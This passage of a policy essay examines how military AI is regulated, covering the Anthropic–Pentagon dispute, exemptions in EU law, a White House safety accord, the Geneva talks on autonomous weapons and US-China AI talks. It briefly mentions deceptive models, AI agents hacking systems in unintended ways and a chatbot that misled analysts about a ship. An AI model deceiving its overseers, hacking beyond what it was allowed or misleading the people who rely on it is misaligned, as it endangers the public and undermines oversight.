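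The dispute closely follows the steps of securitization. Hegseth declared a threat and took exceptional measures. Judges were one of the audiences whose acceptance he needed, and Judge Lin refused. The D.C. Circuit had been more deferential from the start. When it declined to suspend the designation in April, it weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

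This case is weaker evidence that treating AI as a security matter always lowers safety standards. The Pentagon had accepted the same two limits for more than a year, while it was already worried about China. Policy then changed under an administration openly hostile to the company. This also counts against the idea that competition between states makes such outcomes unavoidable.

By Starr's standard, neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon should decide alone how much risk from autonomous weapons or surveillance the public will accept. Allowing "all lawful uses" leaves the decision to the Pentagon wherever legislators haven't yet passed a law. Anthropic's terms filled part of that gap, but nobody elected Anthropic, and it could change its terms at any time. Congress would be a better place to settle the question. In July, a defence bill there included a ban on designating American companies for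 declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld is narrower than the one Hegseth originally announced. JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit*, written before the September ruling, explains that military contractors could still do business with Anthropic but could not use its products in Pentagon work on covered systems. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court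 will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, other AI companies have good reason to hesitate before refusing the Pentagon's terms.

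## Do the rules on AI leave out its military use?

Hardly any law written for AI restricts armed forces, which is partly why Anthropic's two contract terms mattered. But armies were already subject to a good deal of older law, and the rules for civilian AI are weaker than they may seem. Both points count against the argument that military AI should come first because civilian AI has statutes and regulators while armies can do as they like.

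### Exemptions in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is probably the world's most extensive AI law. It excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private contractor.

The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. If a company sells the same system to hospitals and armies, the Act still covers the system. An army's surveillance software also comes under the Act once police use it for ordinary law enforcement. But an army's own use of a commercial system is exempt, and so is anything a defence ministry builds only for its own use.

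The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in the same year. Its exemption for armies is blunter: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope". Governments may also choose not to apply the convention to national security activities, such as intelligence work, provided they respect international law and democratic institutions.

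The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and the AI Act's preamble describes international law as the more appropriate framework for lethal force. The Council of Europe's founding statute has kept defence out of its remit since 1949. Neither body could easily have regulated military AI, so the exemptions don't mean that either judged it safe.

Even so, the gap is real, and it extends beyond weapons. Suppose a European army trained a very capable model purely for its own use and then lost control of it. The danger could be as great as with a commercial model, but the Act's safety duties would never have applied.

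### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its name comes from the term Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Amodei signed for Anthropic four days after the company lost its case in the D.C. Circuit.

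The accord is two pages long and asks companies that train and deploy the most capable models to set up four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
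3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

The accord's biological and chemical provisions cover what a model might help someone make. Nothing in the four layers deals with autonomous weapons, targeting or military intelligence. Mahmood's opinion column *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (2026) criticises the accord for ignoring drones, autonomous weapons and rogue AI agents that could launch cyberattacks. The criticism about rogue agents goes too far, since the accord does call on companies to prevent unintended hacking. But that provision would not cover an agent that a government orders to attack another country's power grid, because the hacking would be intended.

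Armies might still benefit indirectly. They often use versions of the same models that companies sell to everyone else, so a control that catches a deceptive model during training would protect soldiers too.

However, the accord hardly proves that civilian AI is well regulated. It creates no legal duties, though it says legislators might eventually turn its measures into law. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the signing, the vice president also praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

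The US government's early access to new models is voluntary too. In May the Commerce Department's AI testing centre announced that several leading developers had agreed to let it examine models before release. An executive order later formalised the arrangement. According to the consultancy EY, the administration had shelved an earlier draft of the order after officials and companies worried about its effect on innovation.

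### Rules that armies already have

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies to AI as to any other means of fighting. Armies must distinguish fighters from civilians and not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires attackers to "do everything feasible to verify" that a target is military. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Investigators could therefore judge the strike on the school in Minab without any law that mentions AI.

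The law of war deals poorly with honest mistakes, which faulty software tends to produce. A commander who bombs a school sincerely believing it is a naval base has usually not committed a war crime, although the commander's country may still owe compensation. If an error comes from a database, a program and several hurried officers, it may be impossible to hold any one person responsible.

The law of armed conflict also leaves a gap, because it covers how armies fight but not how they enter a war by mistake. The United Nations Charter forbids aggression, but no treaty requires a government's early-warning software to be reliable or an analyst to check a chatbot's claims about a foreign ship. If most of the catastrophic danger from military AI comes from mistakes between great powers, this gap is more serious than the exemption in the AI Act.

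The same 1977 protocol obliges its members to check whether each new weapon or method of warfare would be legal to use. Only a minority of states are known to have a regular procedure for this, and the defence ministry usually conducts the review, mostly in secret. These reviews suit missiles better than language models, because a missile behaves much the same from year to year, while a company may update its model every few months. It is also unclear whether software that only recommends targets counts as a weapon or method of warfare.

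The Pentagon has a more specific policy, Directive 3000.09, which it revised in 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't mean that someone must approve every strike, though people often read it that way. The directive does require realistic testing, and senior officials must approve many new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy defence secretary can waive that review if the military need is urgent.

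The 2023 directive leaves out cyber tools and any software that isn't part of a weapon system. So it would not apply to the chatbot that misled analysts about the Chinese ship, or to the military hacking agents that worry Dubber and Lazar. It is also an internal policy, so the Pentagon's leaders can change it without asking Congress.

The UN General Assembly has passed several resolutions on military AI, none of them binding. In December 2024, 159 states voted for one affirming that international law applies to AI in the military domain. The same month, 166 states voted for more talks on autonomous weapons, and three, including Russia, voted against. The United States had supported such talks but voted against a similar resolution in 2025.

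### A deadline in Geneva, but no promise of a treaty

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. The member states met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted them to conclude one by the end of that year.

About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that they consider existing humanitarian law sufficient, while the Red Cross thinks it fails to deal with some of the specific risks of autonomous weapons. The proposals beforehand differed mainly over timing and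 legal force:

| Who proposed it | Length of talks | Legal status of the result |
|---|---|---|
| The chair of the conference | Two years | Binding |
| Britain, France and Germany | Not reported | Left open |
| United States | Five years | Not binding |

The conference takes decisions by consensus, so any member can block one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how this weakened the text. On Monday Russia blocked the agenda. By Thursday evening nearly every important word had bracketed alternatives, such as "consider and formulate" for "negotiate". On Friday night the supporters of a treaty gave up the promise of a binding protocol. At about two in the morning they proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had been replaced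 with "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies describe the same result. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without deciding whether it will be binding. The treaty's supporters therefore got the chair's timetable but not the chair's legal commitment. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed merely to talk "for the 14th year".

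The pessimists have the better case. Russia and the United States can still veto any binding text in 2028, and neither has given a reason to think it will change its mind. Løvold thinks governments that want a treaty should now pursue it elsewhere, as they did for landmines in the 1990s. That would remove the veto, but the countries with the most advanced military AI could then stay out.

Even a strong treaty might leave out much of what armies do with AI. Maven, Lavender and the chatbot in the ship incident only advised people, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered them. Some campaigners want rules on AI in targeting more generally, but the Geneva mandate doesn't guarantee them.

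### Nuclear weapons and the talks between Washington and Beijing

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). This is a political commitment, and neither side can check whether the other is keeping it. It also addresses the least likely way AI might cause a nuclear war. A president could order a launch because of a false AI warning without breaking the commitment. In December 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution on the wider risks of AI in nuclear command and control, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

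The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in May 2026 was another chance to discuss those risks. The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concludes that the conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. But the members could not agree on a final document at all, so their failure to address AI is weak evidence of whether they would accept limits on it.

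The United States and China have made more progress with each other, though it is modest. During Xi's state visit in late September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). In its account of the meeting, China added that AI "must be kept under human control". A week later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

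The talks continued anyway. In early November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that big disputes over AI chips and export controls remained.

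The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Bessent's account is right, the agreement covers far more than the 2024 statement, since it isn't limited to nuclear weapons. But "involved" is weaker than "control". People were involved in the decision to strike Minab and in the order to prepare to board the Chinese ship.

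Lonergan argues that the September agreements are best understood as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and accidents less likely to escalate. They include no enforcement or verification and don't restrain either country's AI. That description seems fair, and such measures can be worth having. If American troops had boarded the ship and found ordinary cargo, Washington could have used a working channel to explain the error within hours, though Beijing might not have believed the explanation.

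Actual limits look much further away. Mahmood reports that some US policymakers want to extend their country's lead over China to as much as two years before negotiating, hoping that China will then accept worse terms. China could just as well try harder to catch up.

### Is military AI the least regulated kind?

Some cases from the past year, and one that hasn't happened, show how uneven the rules are on both sides.

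| Case | Rules that already apply | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A false AI report leads troops to prepare to board a foreign ship | The law of the sea and the UN Charter | A common US standard for checking intelligence produced with AI |
| A missile hits a school because a target database is out of date | The law of armed conflict | An independent investigation, and usually any penalty for an honest mistake |
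| A company's AI agent breaks into a government website | Computer crime laws, if they fit a case in which nobody intended the break-in | In many countries, a duty to report the incident quickly |
| A chatbot helps a terrorist make a pathogen | Criminal law | In many countries, compulsory safety tests before a model's release |

Existing law therefore does apply to military AI. A soldier who deliberately uses AI to murder civilians is breaking some of the best-established law. By contrast, a company that releases a dangerous model may not be breaking any law, depending on where it operates. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to assess severe risks and report serious incidents, and California passed a narrower law of this kind in 2025. The White House accord contains similar but non-binding commitments.

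A more defensible claim is that military AI has fewer outside checks. Someone injured by a commercial product can often sue its maker, and a regulator or journalist can usually buy the product and test it. A family in Minab has almost no chance of suing the US government in an American court, and the Pentagon hasn't published its own investigation. Defence ministries write most of the detailed rules for military AI, interpret them and decide whether anyone has broken them. The AI companies do much the same under the accord, though with an outside auditor.

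The lack of regulation is evidence that military AI is neglected, but it doesn't show how dangerous military AI is, so it doesn't establish that the issue deserves priority. Extra effort may also achieve very little where great powers keep blocking new rules, as in Geneva. But the United States could close some gaps without waiting for Russia or China to agree. It could adopt a single standard for verifying intelligence produced with AI, or extend its directive on autonomous weapons to decision-support systems.
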